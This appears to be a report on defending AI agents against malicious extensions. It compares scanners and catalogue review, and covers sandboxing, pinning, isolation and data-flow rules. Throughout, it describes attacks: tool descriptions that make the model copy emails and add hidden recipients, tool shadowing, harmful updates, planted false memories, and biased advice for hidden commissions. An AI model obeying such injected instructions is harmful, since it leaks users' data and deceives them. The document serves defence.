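VirusTotal's recall was 21.6% on the full test but 87.9% on the 703 real samples alone, mainly because most of the real samples delivered malware, which VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the time. It did badly on the other real attacks, catching only 3 of the 18 skills that copied data and 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. The generated skills cover many kinds of attack more evenly, so known malware makes up much less of the full test. VirusTotal caught about 7% of the malicious skills outside the real samples.

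Guo's team attributes the difference to what VirusTotal can recognise, such as known malicious programs and download chains. Hindsight probably helped too, because the real samples came from campaigns that security companies had already investigated, while the generated skills were new. VirusTotal itself had analysed 314 of hightower6eu's skills by early February. The 99.3% figure is therefore evidence of how well VirusTotal recognises these campaigns after their discovery, and weaker evidence of how well it would recognise a new campaign on its first day.

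VirusTotal ranked below the top two scanners on the real samples, although Guo and colleagues suggest it was one of them. Cisco's model-based scanner had the highest recall, at 98.2%. The paper's text gives no overall figure for Sentry, but its results for the four most common behaviours imply a recall between 92% and 96%, which is above VirusTotal's. Even so, the gap is smaller on the real samples, which makes VirusTotal look far more useful than the full benchmark does, especially as it flagged only four harmless skills.

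### What the false alarms mean for a catalogue

The benchmark contains almost as many malicious skills as harmless ones, a far higher share than in a real catalogue. At the 0.16% rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed, a catalogue of 100,000 skills would contain 160 malicious ones. Sentry's full scanner would catch 98.4% of these, or about 157. It would also flag 937 out of every 4,000 harmless skills, or about 23,400 of the 99,840 in the catalogue.

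The last column below is the scanner's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are right.

| Scanner and recall used | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full benchmark (98.4%) | 157 | 23,400 | 0.7% |
| VirusTotal, full benchmark (21.6%) | 35 | 100 | 26% |
| VirusTotal, real samples only (87.9%) | 141 | 100 | 58% |

Sentry's precision was 80.5% in the benchmark, but in this catalogue only about one alarm in 150 would be correct, even with the same error rates. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take almost 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

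Precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *r* is recall, *f* is the share of harmless skills the scanner flags, and *p* is the share of all skills that are malicious. When *p* is only 0.0016, *f* matters far more than *r*. For half of Sentry's alarms to be right, it could flag only about 0.16% of harmless skills, or roughly 6 of the 4,000 instead of 937.

This also makes F1, the score researchers often use to rank scanners, a poor guide for a catalogue. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. On the benchmark, Sentry had an F1 of 88.6% and VirusTotal 35.5%. With the rates in the first two rows of the table, Sentry's F1 would be about 1% and VirusTotal's about 23%.

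The calculation assumes the benchmark's rates would hold in a real catalogue, which is doubtful. The benchmark's mix of attacks differs from the real one, as the two VirusTotal rows show. The 0.16% figure is probably also too low, but with 400 malicious skills Sentry's precision would still be under 2%. The false-alarm rates come from popular skills, and less popular ones may be easier or harder to judge.

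The estimate of 100 false alarms for VirusTotal is especially uncertain. It rests on only four errors in 4,000, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 30 and 250. The harmless skills had also passed ClawHub's screening, which has included VirusTotal since February 2026, so VirusTotal had probably helped to select them. OpenClaw says that VirusTotal reports a problem in 7.75% of all skills on ClawHub. At that rate, VirusTotal would flag 7,750 of the 100,000 skills, though the figure probably includes milder warnings from Code Insight.

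### Tools built for packages or for prompt injection

Catalogue operators might hope to reuse existing software package scanners or prompt injection detectors. Guo and colleagues tested five such scanners and six such detectors on the same skills.

| Tool | Designed for | Recall | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Packages | 15.4% | 49 |
| OSSGadget | Packages | 97.3% | 3,587 |
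| Llama Guard 3 | Screening text sent to a model | 12.9% | 6 |
| DataSentinel | Prompt injection | 99.7% | 3,979 |

All eleven tools either missed most malicious skills or flagged many harmless ones, and one did both. A package scanner looks for dangerous code, suspicious dependencies and harmful program files, so it can miss an attack in the written instructions. A prompt-injection detector looks for suspicious commands in text, so it can miss an attack in a script. It can also flag harmless skills, because every skill is full of commands. One detector, Attention Tracker, flagged all 7,944 skills.

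Combining one tool of each kind doesn't solve the problem. If the catalogue flags a skill when either tool flags it, it gets the false alarms of both. One such pair flagged every skill in the benchmark. If both tools must agree, false alarms fall, sometimes to zero, but the pairs with no false alarms caught at most 5% of the malicious skills.

Suppose a calendar skill tells the agent to install a helper program. The package scanner finds an ordinary installation command, and the prompt-injection detector finds an ordinary instruction. The installation is suspicious because a calendar skill doesn't need this helper, but combining the two tools' results wouldn't reveal that, since neither tool compares the helper with the skill's purpose.

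Guo's team also combined a strong skill scanner with one tool of each kind and required all three to agree. This cut the false-alarm rate to 1.2–1.6%, but recall fell to about 36%. In the 100,000-skill catalogue, this method would catch about 58 malicious skills and raise 1,200 to 1,600 false alarms. The researchers don't consider this an improvement, but the operators of a catalogue with few reviewers might prefer it to handling 23,400 false alarms.

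### How ClawHub combines its scanners

ClawHub adopted VirusTotal in February 2026, after ClawHavoc, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. OpenClaw describes the original process as follows:

1. ClawHub bundles a new skill's files and computes a hash of the bundle.
2. It looks for the hash in VirusTotal's database. If it finds no earlier Code Insight verdict, it uploads the whole skill.
3. Code Insight reads the instructions and any scripts, and judges what the skill would do.
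4. ClawHub approves a benign skill, adds a warning to a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. It scans all active skills again every day, in case a clean skill has turned malicious.

OpenClaw warned at the time that this was "not a silver bullet", because malicious instructions in plain language don't match a virus signature. It then added ClawScan, in which an OpenAI Codex agent rates each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. The agent receives results from VirusTotal, a set of static rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a scanner that can use a language model to look for hidden instructions and undisclosed behaviour. The agent also considers the skill's origin and moderation history. ClawHub's *Openclaw Skill Scanner* (2026), a report on one of the registry's own listings, notes that ClawScan doesn't run the skill, so ClawHub uses the first three methods but not the sandbox.

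*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares the scanners' results on 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of them, VirusTotal 7.75% and the static rules 6.6%. Only 0.69% of the skills were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one. Much of this disagreement comes from SkillSpector's high flag rate. OpenClaw's published counts imply that SkillSpector flagged about nine in ten of the skills that only one scanner flagged.

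With the judge, ClawScan rated only 206 skills (0.3%) malicious, so blocking them would disrupt the registry far less than blocking everything SkillSpector flagged. But it rated another 25,504 skills (38% of the registry) suspicious. That is too many for ClawHub to investigate by hand, and a label that common gives users little help in choosing a skill.

VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged only 14. OpenClaw concludes that the two tools detect different risks. That is likely, but these numbers can't show which tool is better at finding malicious skills, because ClawScan received VirusTotal's results before it gave its verdict. If ClawScan relies on those results to identify malware, it will agree with VirusTotal even when VirusTotal is wrong.

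OpenClaw has published ClawScan's code so that researchers can propose improvements. Its *ClawScan* (2026) page includes a configuration that OpenClaw says matches ClawHub's. In the July version, this configuration lists SkillSpector, the static rules and GPT-5.5 as the judge, but not VirusTotal. An outside test of that configuration might therefore miss some malware that ClawHub would catch.

### Newer detectors

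Several research teams have tried to reduce a language model's false alarms or cost without lowering its recall. Their tests differ, so the rows below don't form a ranking.

| Detector | Test set | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 100 real malicious skills, 100 popular ones | 92% | 5% |
| Locate-and-Judge | 21 skills with planted attacks, 120 clean ones | 52% | 0% |
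| SkillSecurer | 345 skills with planted attacks, 130 probably harmless ones | 100% | 35% |
| SkillLite | MalSkillBench | 87% | 5.1% |
| SkillLite | 157 real malicious skills, 299 harmless ones | 74% | 4.8% |

SkillSecurer, by Mecca and colleagues, prompts a model to review the whole skill, quote any suspicious text and propose a repair. The program discards quotations that don't appear in the skill. The researchers used a stricter measure than most, because a detector had to identify the planted attack, not just flag the skill that contained it. With Claude Sonnet 5, SkillSecurer identified all 345 planted attacks.

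Most of that success seems to come from the model. SkillSpector identified about 99% of the planted attacks with the same model, but less than a third without one. SkillSecurer was also less accurate with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 91.7% on one part of the test and 97.0% on the other. The researchers couldn't use Claude Fable 5 because its cybersecurity safeguards stopped every run.

SkillSecurer reported 87 weaknesses in 45 of the 130 probably harmless skills. Reviewers confirmed 74 of them as real, though none of the skills appeared malicious. These reports are useful to a developer who wants to fix a skill, but a catalogue that blocked every skill SkillSecurer flagged would lose about a third of its legitimate skills.

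*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillLite, a tool for organisations that don't want to send private code to an outside company. It uses a small model that can run on local hardware. Fixed rules first collect the skill's risky actions. The model works out what the skill should need for its stated task, then judges whether the task justifies those actions. Without the rules, recall on another benchmark fell from 96% to 33%, and without the step that works out the skill's needs it fell to 29%.

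At the rates measured on MalSkillBench, SkillLite would catch about 139 malicious skills in the 100,000-skill catalogue and raise about 5,100 false alarms. That is far fewer false alarms than 23,400, but only about one alarm in 38 would be correct. SkillLite was less sensitive to the real malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' study, missing about a quarter of them. The team says it mainly missed skills whose risky actions seemed to fit their stated purpose. SkillLite took about 27 seconds per skill on MalSkillBench, so one machine would need roughly a month to scan the full catalogue.

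Locate-and-Judge, by Etteib and colleagues, reduces the cost much further. A very small model picks the five passages that draw most of its attention, and a larger model reads only those. Scanning 134,934 skills this way cost about $34, compared with $76 for having the larger model read every skill in full. SkillSecurer costs 7 to 9 cents per skill, so scanning the same number would cost roughly $9,000 to $13,000.

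Etteib's team reports a precision of 83%, excluding disputed and dual-use skills. Including every flagged skill lowers the precision to 36%. This is still far higher than the catalogue calculation gives for Sentry or SkillLite, and it comes from real marketplaces, but the recall is much lower.

MalSkills also did better in practice than its laboratory results suggest. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its scan of seven catalogues would have raised about 7,500 false alarms, but it flagged only 620 skills in total. This may be because the harmless half of the laboratory test consisted of popular skills, which do more than ordinary ones and so look riskier. If so, the calculation for Sentry may also overstate its false alarms, since its test used popular skills too.

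### The case for scanning anyway

Live malicious skills have passed these checks, including the five that Unit 42 found on ClawHub. Defenders say scanning is still worthwhile because it removes low-effort mass campaigns. The evidence supports them for known malware. Once a scanner can detect the pattern behind a campaign such as ClawHavoc, ClawHub can block every copy and ban the accounts, which OpenClaw says it does automatically.

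Nobody has measured how much scanning has reduced attacks on ClawHub. A fall in detections after February could mean that attackers gave up, moved to another catalogue or became harder to detect. The benefit of scanning also depends on attackers continuing to reuse the same material, and language models make it easier to vary that material. Guo's team generated its 3,214 working malicious skills with a model running on its own hardware, and VirusTotal missed more than nine in ten of them.

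## Limiting what an installed extension can do

Scanners and reviewers miss some malicious extensions, so a host also needs ways to limit the damage an installed one can do. Each limit covers only some attacks. For example, a sandbox can restrict malicious code but not malicious text. Strict rules on where data may go also block legitimate work.

Suppose a user connects a legitimate email tool and a malicious note-taking tool to the same assistant. The note-taking tool is a program on the user's laptop that copies notes to its author's server, as many legitimate note-taking tools do. It also searches the laptop for saved access keys and steals them. In the tool's description, the author tells the model to copy recent emails into every note and to add a hidden recipient to every email the user sends. The defences below deal differently with the stolen keys, the copied emails and the hidden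 recipient.

### Pinning and signing

Pinning is the main defence against rug pulls, provided the host checks code against the pinned hash before running it. The agents affected by Plugin4Shell did not do this check.

Tool descriptions from a remote server need a separate pin because they aren't among the installed files. When the user approves a tool, the host can save a hash of its name, description and input fields. It then checks what the server sends each time against that hash, and disables the tool if anything has changed. Kraishan recommends that the host do the pinning. The public registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the host has nothing to compare the first copy with.

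MCP itself helps only a little. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version no longer allows a server's tool list to vary between connections. But the list may still change over time and may depend on the account the user logs in with, so a dishonest operator could hide a tool from a reviewer's account. Servers should notify subscribed hosts of changes, but a host can't rely on an attacker to do so.

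A publisher's cryptographic signature shows that a file came from whoever holds a particular key. Checking it can expose an imitation, or an update from someone who has stolen a GitHub account but not the signing key. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose own developer published the harmful version and could have signed it. Kraishan describes signing and records of how a package was built as largely absent from the MCP ecosystem.

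Pinning the notes tool's description keeps the model from reading malicious instructions that its author adds after approval, but preserves any that were already there at approval. Security fixes also have to wait for a review.

### Permissions that the host enforces

A phone's operating system blocks an app from reading the user's contacts unless the user agrees. MCP tools instead carry *annotations*, which are hints about whether a tool only reads data, might destroy something, is safe to repeat, or reaches outside systems. If a hint is missing, the host is supposed to assume the riskier answer.

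The Model Context Protocol maintainers note that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. Trusting the label can also help an attacker. According to Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), Codex's command-line agent can approve read-only tools automatically but always needs the user's approval for destructive ones. A host that applied this rule to unknown servers would give the notes tool's author a reason to label the tool read-only.

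An enforced permission is a rule that the host checks outside the model. In Progent, a research system, these rules specify which tools can be called and what data can be passed to them. A rule that the email tool may send only to saved contacts would block emails to the hidden recipient, whatever the model had read. It would also block the user's first email to a new client. The copied emails are harder to block with such rules, because the notes tool is meant to save text.

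*Weighing the Envelope* tested a warning that told the model to inspect a tool's code before using it and to refuse if it couldn't. In tests on three hosts with three models, the warning cut the rate at which the model went along with a malicious tool from 90.6% to 9.4%. When the attacker had also planted a false memory that the user had approved the tool, the rate rose to 61.7%. Telling the model that its memories were unverified brought the rate down to 4.4%. The warning clearly helps, but the model still weighs it against other text, which can include text supplied by an attacker.

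### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a program can do even if the model has been completely deceived. If the notes program can open only its own folder, it can't read the saved keys.

Network limits help less in this example. The notes tool needs to copy notes to its author's server, so the sandbox has to allow a connection that can also carry the stolen emails. Network limits also can't stop the message to the hidden recipient, because the legitimate email tool sends it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about any sandbox that permits email, since an injected instruction can produce a message that looks ordinary.

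A sandbox around the agent would contain a fake prerequisite like ClawHavoc's if the agent installed it, but not if the user pasted the install command into their own Terminal.

Sandboxing usually blocks some access that an agent needs. A coding agent that can't reach the network can't download the packages a project needs, and every exception gives an attacker more opportunities. Speed is becoming less of a problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes DeltaBox, which saves or restores an agent's state in a few milliseconds by recording only what changed. Another system in the review groups an agent's actions so that it can undo them, and it reversed them every time in its developers' tests, although no sandbox can recall a sent email.

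### Narrow and short-lived credentials

An access token's *scopes* define what a program may do with the user's account, such as read or send messages. A notes tool whose token covers only notes can't open the user's mailbox directly.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to accept tokens issued for another service. It also recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more only when a task needs them. This leaves a gap when a server doesn't specify which scopes it needs, because the host then requests every scope the server supports. The reasoning is that a general-purpose host can't determine which scopes matter, and the user can decide on the consent screen. But the same guidance warns that users give up on screens that list too many scopes.

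Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen token works, although malware that stays on the laptop can steal the replacement. The hidden-recipient attack doesn't require a stolen token, because the agent sends the email with the email tool's valid one, which is another case of the confused-deputy problem. A token that allows drafts but not sending would stop this attack if the user notices the extra address before pressing Send, but it adds a step to every message.

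### Separate contexts and IsolateGPT

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of giving each extension its own context. All three researchers behind the 2023 study of ChatGPT plugins helped develop the system, which was earlier called SecGPT.

Each extension runs in a *spoke*, a separate process with its own language model and memory. A central *hub* receives the user's requests and carries every message between spokes. Suppose the user asks to email a report stored in a cloud drive:

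1. The hub's planning model chooses the email extension and predicts that it will need the cloud drive.
2. The hub starts the email spoke and gives it the request, plus any stored data the user agrees to share.
3. The email spoke asks for help with retrieving a file. The hub replies with a fixed format for the request and the answer.
4. The hub compares the request with its own plan and asks the user for permission, adding a warning if the request is unexpected.
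5. The file returns through the hub, again with the user's consent. The user also has to approve the email before it goes out.

Ordinary code, not a language model, passes the messages and checks their format, so a malicious extension can't override the rules by writing instructions in a message. It can still put harmful text in a field that accepts free text.

The researchers compared IsolateGPT with an otherwise similar system in which extensions shared a context, using GPT-4 for both. Without isolation, 20.2% of 1,598 attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% (about 120) got as far as asking the user for permission, and would have gone further if the user had allowed them. Every one of those requests carried a warning, but the researchers did not measure how users responded to the warnings.

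Case studies show that separating extensions prevents both manipulation and accidental leaks. When extensions shared a context, a malicious ride-hailing extension made the model add $10 to a competitor's fare. In another test, the user told a health extension about recent heart surgery and later asked a travel extension to book a flight. Without isolation, the model passed the medical details to the travel extension, though neither extension was malicious. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission before sharing them.

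IsolateGPT gave correct final answers as often as the other system, but it was slower.

| Type of request | Number tested | Shared context | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension needed | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One extension | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several extensions | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several extensions exchanging data | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

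The paper's headline result is that the delay stayed under 30% for three quarters of requests, but 42 of the 103 requests used no extension. When a request used several extensions, the average time roughly doubled. IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run on a sample of the requests. Models have become much faster and cheaper since, but IsolateGPT still needs the extra planning steps.

In the example, the notes tool's description would no longer reach the model that writes the user's emails, so it could not add the hidden recipient. If the notes spoke requested recent emails during an unrelated task, the user would see a warning. But if the user had asked for notes on today's emails, the request would match the hub's plan, and the emails would go to the attacker's server with the user's permission. Wu and colleagues also exclude attacks within a single extension from their scope.

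The hub is itself vulnerable because its planning model reads every extension's description. Wu and colleagues assume that someone has vetted those descriptions. *ACE* (2025) drops this assumption and describes three attacks on IsolateGPT: one manipulates the planner, one takes over the part of the hub that reads extensions' answers, and one disrupts the order of the steps. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, found a similar problem in a newer design, where a language model shortlists tools for the main agent. A poisoned description could fully control the shortlist.

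This kind of isolation is not yet normal practice. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate separation between tools in the agents it studied. Tools called one after another shared the same context, and their results remained in it.

### CaMeL and rules on where data may flow

Data-flow rules control what happens to information after the agent has read it. The best-known system of this kind for AI agents is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025. It uses two models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted material, such as incoming messages, and has no tools.

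Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting. The privileged model writes three steps: read the chat, extract the address, send the message. An ordinary program called the interpreter carries them out, using the quarantined model to extract the address. If someone has planted an instruction in the chat, the quarantined model may return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the plan.

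The wrong address would still be dangerous, so the interpreter labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against a policy. A policy might block messages to an address that came from an untrusted chat, or stop a private document from being sent to someone who isn't allowed to read it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while performing comparably on users' tasks.

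AgentDojo's attacks arrive in the data that tools return. A malicious extension can also attack through its description, which is harder for CaMeL to stop because the privileged model needs the tools' descriptions to plan. If the notes tool's description led that model to write the attacker's address directly into the plan, the address might count as trusted, as fixed text in the plan does in CaMeLoT's labelling scheme, for example. A rule that checks where the recipient's address came from would then miss the hidden recipient.

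A rule restricting who can read the emails would still protect the copies, because the notes server is not a permitted reader. The host could close the other gap by showing the planner only descriptions that someone has vetted or that the host has generated from the tool's code. It can't generate descriptions for a remote server whose code it can't see.

CaMeLoT, from September 2026, adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a map of possible steps and tests the map against rules such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model receives the sequence of steps that broke it and tries to repair the plan. This avoids finding the problem halfway through a task, but because the map is simplified, CaMeLoT can reject some safe plans.

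### What data-flow rules cost

The main drawback is *label creep*. Once an agent has read something confidential, the system has to treat everything it writes afterwards as potentially confidential, so it blocks more and more ordinary actions. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of tasks to test whether rearranging the agents could prevent this. Keeping sensitive tools with a few agents and linking agents directly both helped. In one comparison, routing everything through a central agent, in a layout like IsolateGPT's, made about five percentage points more of the tool calls sensitive than direct links did. No arrangement solved the problem, so the researchers conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

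*Flowsh* (2026) measured the effect on an agent's command line. The agent completed 88.2% of office-type knowledge tasks when users could approve exceptions to the rules, but only 58.8% when the system blocked every violation. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the completion rate fell from 67.8% to 61.8%. Much of the agent's usefulness, especially in office work, therefore depended on a person approving exceptions.

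Two other systems from 2026 try to reduce the blocking. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. It removed more label creep than seven alternatives, though its lead over the best of them was not statistically significant. No attack got past the policy it was protecting.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent open untrusted material in a temporary copy of the conversation. The copy can return only a fixed-form answer, such as one choice from a list, and the main conversation stays free of the restrictive label. An attacker can still make the copy return the wrong choice. APPA also checks each tool call twice, before it runs and before its result enters the context. The first check matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in a single step, because by the time the result could be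 checked, the email would already have been sent.

No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected test runs, while APPA's scores for useful work ranged from 64.2% to 91%. If the runs were independent, the true success rate for attacks like these would probably be below one in 440, but a determined attacker would also try other kinds. The first check also depends on an accurate description of what each tool does, which a notes program that secretly searches for keys would lack. The corresponding author works at the vendor Archestra.

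### Why user approval is weak

Several of these systems ask the user to decide difficult cases. That works only if the user can recognise an attack, which is hard when they can't see everything the model receives, as in the demonstrations on Cursor.

Frequent requests make this worse. If a user answers 50 approval prompts a day and one in 10,000 hides an attack, they would encounter one about every 200 days, after approving some 10,000 harmless requests. Few people would still be reading the prompts carefully by then. The MCP maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents already treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead.

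A better screen would show the facts that distinguish an attack from an ordinary request. For the hidden recipient, it might look like this:

| Typical screen | Better screen |
|---|---|
| The tool's short name | The tool, its publisher and the server's address |
| The beginning of the message | Every recipient and the full text, with nothing out of view |
| Nothing about where the data came from | A note that one address isn't in the user's request and appears in the notes tool's description |
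| Allow or deny | Send without that address, allow once, or deny |

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, warns that two servers can have the same name, so the server's address matters. The note about the unexpected address is the most useful line and the hardest to produce. Text matching would catch a copied address, but other cases would need tracking like that in CaMeL or Sightline.

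The host should also request permission less often, because users are more likely to read a prompt that appears only when private data is about to be sent out or an action can't be undone. IsolateGPT lets users save permissions for a chosen period but still prompts them before an irreversible action, such as sending an email or buying something. It can also check simple values such as dates without involving the user.

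### What MCP and the hosts enforce

The MCP specification calls for user consent in its general principles, but many of its detailed protections are only recommendations.

| Protection | Status in MCP |
|---|---|
| Show the full command before a one-click installation of a local server, and get approval | Required |
| Distrust annotations from untrusted servers | Required |
| Reject tokens issued for another service | Required of servers |
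| Let a person refuse tool calls | Recommended |
| Show the user what data a tool will receive | Recommended |
| Ask for confirmation of sensitive operations | Recommended |
| Run local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges | Recommended |
| Distinguish tools that have the same name | Recommended |

A host can therefore follow every requirement and still run a local server with all the user's privileges. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July version as moving critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Servers can now supply small interactive screens, but with limits. Hosts show them in a sandboxed frame, and Model Context Protocol (2026) states that actions taken there go through the same consent process as other tool calls.

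Hosts differ in what they restrict. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Codex-style agents as running each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files and restricted network access. Claude Code offers modes from full autonomy to approval of every tool call, so its protection depends on the mode the user chooses. ChatGPT leaves part of this choice to the builder of a custom GPT.

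Neither Copilot nor Google's Gemini command-line agent had a reported fix for Plugin4Shell in late September. GitHub offers a read-only mode for tools, but only about 17% of users have switched it on. Most users will probably miss protections that they have to find for themselves.

### Which defence stops which attack

The table below assumes that each defence works as designed and that the host applies it to every extension. "Partly" means the defence stops some versions of the attack or reduces the damage. "If added later" means pinning helps only when the harmful part was not in the approved version. A dash means the result depends on what the changed extension does.

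Almost none of the limits on an installed extension prevent biased advice, because an agent can recommend the product that earns the skill's author the most money without using forbidden data or taking a forbidden action.

| Attack | Pinning and signing | Host permissions | Sandbox | Narrow credentials | Separate contexts | Data-flow rules | User approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in the extension's own code | If added later | No | Mostly | Partly | No | No | No |
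| Malware that the user installs by hand | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Poisoned text that sends data to the extension's author | If added later | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Shadowing of a trusted tool | If added later | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Imitation of a trusted tool | Partly, through signing | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
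| Harmful update to installed files | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Changed code on a remote server, or a changed outside page | No | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Excessive data collection | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Biased advice for a hidden commission | No | No | No | No | No | No | Only if the screen shows the commission |

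## Company-run stores and open registries compared

Most extensions reach a host through a catalogue. Catalogues differ in who may publish, where the code runs, and who can remove or disable an extension later. The usual labels, "closed" and "open", combine these three questions, although the answers don't always go together. For example, the open MCP registry requires publishers to prove control over a domain or a GitHub account, while the directory Anthropic runs doesn't require them to prove that they own a web domain.

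The table follows the operators' written rules in the second half of 2026.

| Catalogue | Who may publish | Where the code runs | What removal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store (being retired) | Some organisations' accounts, but no longer personal ones | In ChatGPT, with Actions on outside servers | OpenAI can take a GPT out of ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT's plugin directory | Verified people and businesses, after review | Outside servers, the user's machine, or both | OpenAI can make a plugin unavailable in ChatGPT and Codex |
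| Anthropic's directory | Anyone on a paid Claude plan, after an automatic scan; some organisations must submit through an owner | The developer's server, or the user's machine for local servers and scripts | Anthropic can delist a server, but users can still add it by its address |
| Official MCP registry | Anyone who controls a GitHub account or web domain | Elsewhere, because the registry stores no code | The maintainers mark the entry as deleted |
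| ClawHub | Almost anyone with a GitHub account | The user's machine | OpenClaw can block downloads and ban the publisher |
| Skills.sh | Anyone who distributes a public skill through its installation program | The user's machine | Vercel, which runs the site, can hide or exclude the listing |

### Proof of identity

OpenAI has the strictest identity check of the six. It rejects plugins published under an unverified personal or business name, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* also requires a developer with a remote server to place a code from the company at a web address on the server's domain. These steps link the plugin to a person or company and to a server.

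The official MCP registry requires each server's name to begin with a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher controls, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. Someone imitating Postmark could not publish under Postmark's domain, but they could open a GitHub account and publish a server called "postmark-mcp" under that account's name. Users would have to notice that the account wasn't Postmark's. On ClawHub, OpenClaw similarly requires any owner included in a plugin's name to match the publishing account.

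Such checks make name squatting harder, but they don't show that a publisher is honest. They also fail if an attacker takes over the real publisher's account.

### Review before listing

To list a plugin with a remote server, a developer must give OpenAI a test account, a video, five examples of the plugin working and three requests that it should not carry out. Automated checks look at the plugin's description, skills and tools, and a review team can test the rest. This process should reveal broken or misleading tools, but it is less likely to reveal a dormant trigger because the developer chooses the examples and supplies the account.

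OpenAI also bars plugins in the public directory from including lifecycle hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. This blocks one way to run code in every session, as the project-init skill did. Developers can still distribute plugins with these hooks for users to install by hand in Codex.

Anthropic lists most submissions after an automatic scan and labels them "Community". It may then select those that seem most useful to Claude users for a closer review, in which it tests each tool, and it labels those that pass "Verified". Testing the most useful connectors first probably covers many users with little work, but a dangerous connector that few people want may never get more than the scan.

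Anthropic also claims less about the security of connectors with the Verified label than it once did. An earlier version of its *Connector verification* said the company had reviewed them "for quality and security". Anthropic now says it has tested them for quality and compatibility, and that verification "isn't a security audit".

Both companies prohibit several of the attacks described earlier. Anthropic forbids hidden instructions, interference with other tools, and directions to fetch new behavioural instructions from outside sources. The last rule covers the method that AIR used with brand-landingpage. OpenAI bars text that steers the model towards or away from other plugins. Expedia's 2023 instruction to "ALWAYS" use its plugin for travel would break that rule. These rules help only if reviewers or scanners notice violations, and MalSkillBench showed how often scanners miss harmful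 instructions.

The MCP registry's maintainers don't scan code. They leave this to package catalogues such as npm and to *aggregators*, marketplaces that copy the registry's entries and may add their own checks.

Skills.sh has three outside security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, audit its skills. Vercel's *About skills.sh* states that the site excludes a skill entirely only if it fails every partner's audit. This rule is lenient because scanners seldom agree, as Holzbauer and colleagues found with skills from this site. The site also hides skills flagged as malicious from search results and rankings, but anyone with the direct link can still install them after a warning, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*.

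### Changes after listing

OpenAI scans the remote servers in its directory daily and compares their tools with the published definitions. Suppose a notes server deletes its archiving tool, changes its search tool and adds a tool that creates notes. The next scan removes the archiving tool from the directory immediately. ChatGPT keeps using the old definition of the search tool until the changed version passes automated checks, and the new tool stays hidden until it passes too.

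This works much like pinning a tool's description, except that OpenAI does it for every user. It should stop a simple version of the fact-of-the-day attack, in which the operator replaces a harmless description with a harmful one after approval, as long as the automated checks flag the new text.

The protection doesn't cover the server's code. OpenAI keeps a copy of each definition but not of the program behind it, and changes to the program take effect before any scan. A remote email tool could start sending hidden copies of emails to its developer without changing its description, as postmark-mcp did through an update to local code. A tool's results can also change without a new review, so they could be used for prompt injection.

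OpenAI requires a new plugin, with a new review, if the server moves to a different host. In the registry census, 370 servers had made such a move. When a connector's address changes at Anthropic, existing connections keep using the old one, and users have to remove the connector and add it again to switch. An attacker who changed the address in a listing would therefore reach only new users.

Anthropic warns that developers can change their tools at any time and advises users to "monitor for unexpected changes in tool behavior". Users who never saw the original description will find this hard.

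Publishers can't edit a version's entry in the MCP registry once it is online and, according to Model Context Protocol, can't currently delete a server either. This preserves a useful record for researchers, but an unchanged entry can point to a remote server whose behaviour changes.

### Removing an extension

Removal can mean hiding a listing from search, blocking new installations or disabling copies that people already have. Only disabling helps existing users, and it is easiest when the company that runs the catalogue also runs the assistant and the extension's code is on an outside server. For example, OpenAI can stop ChatGPT from contacting such a server, but it can't recover data the server has already received.

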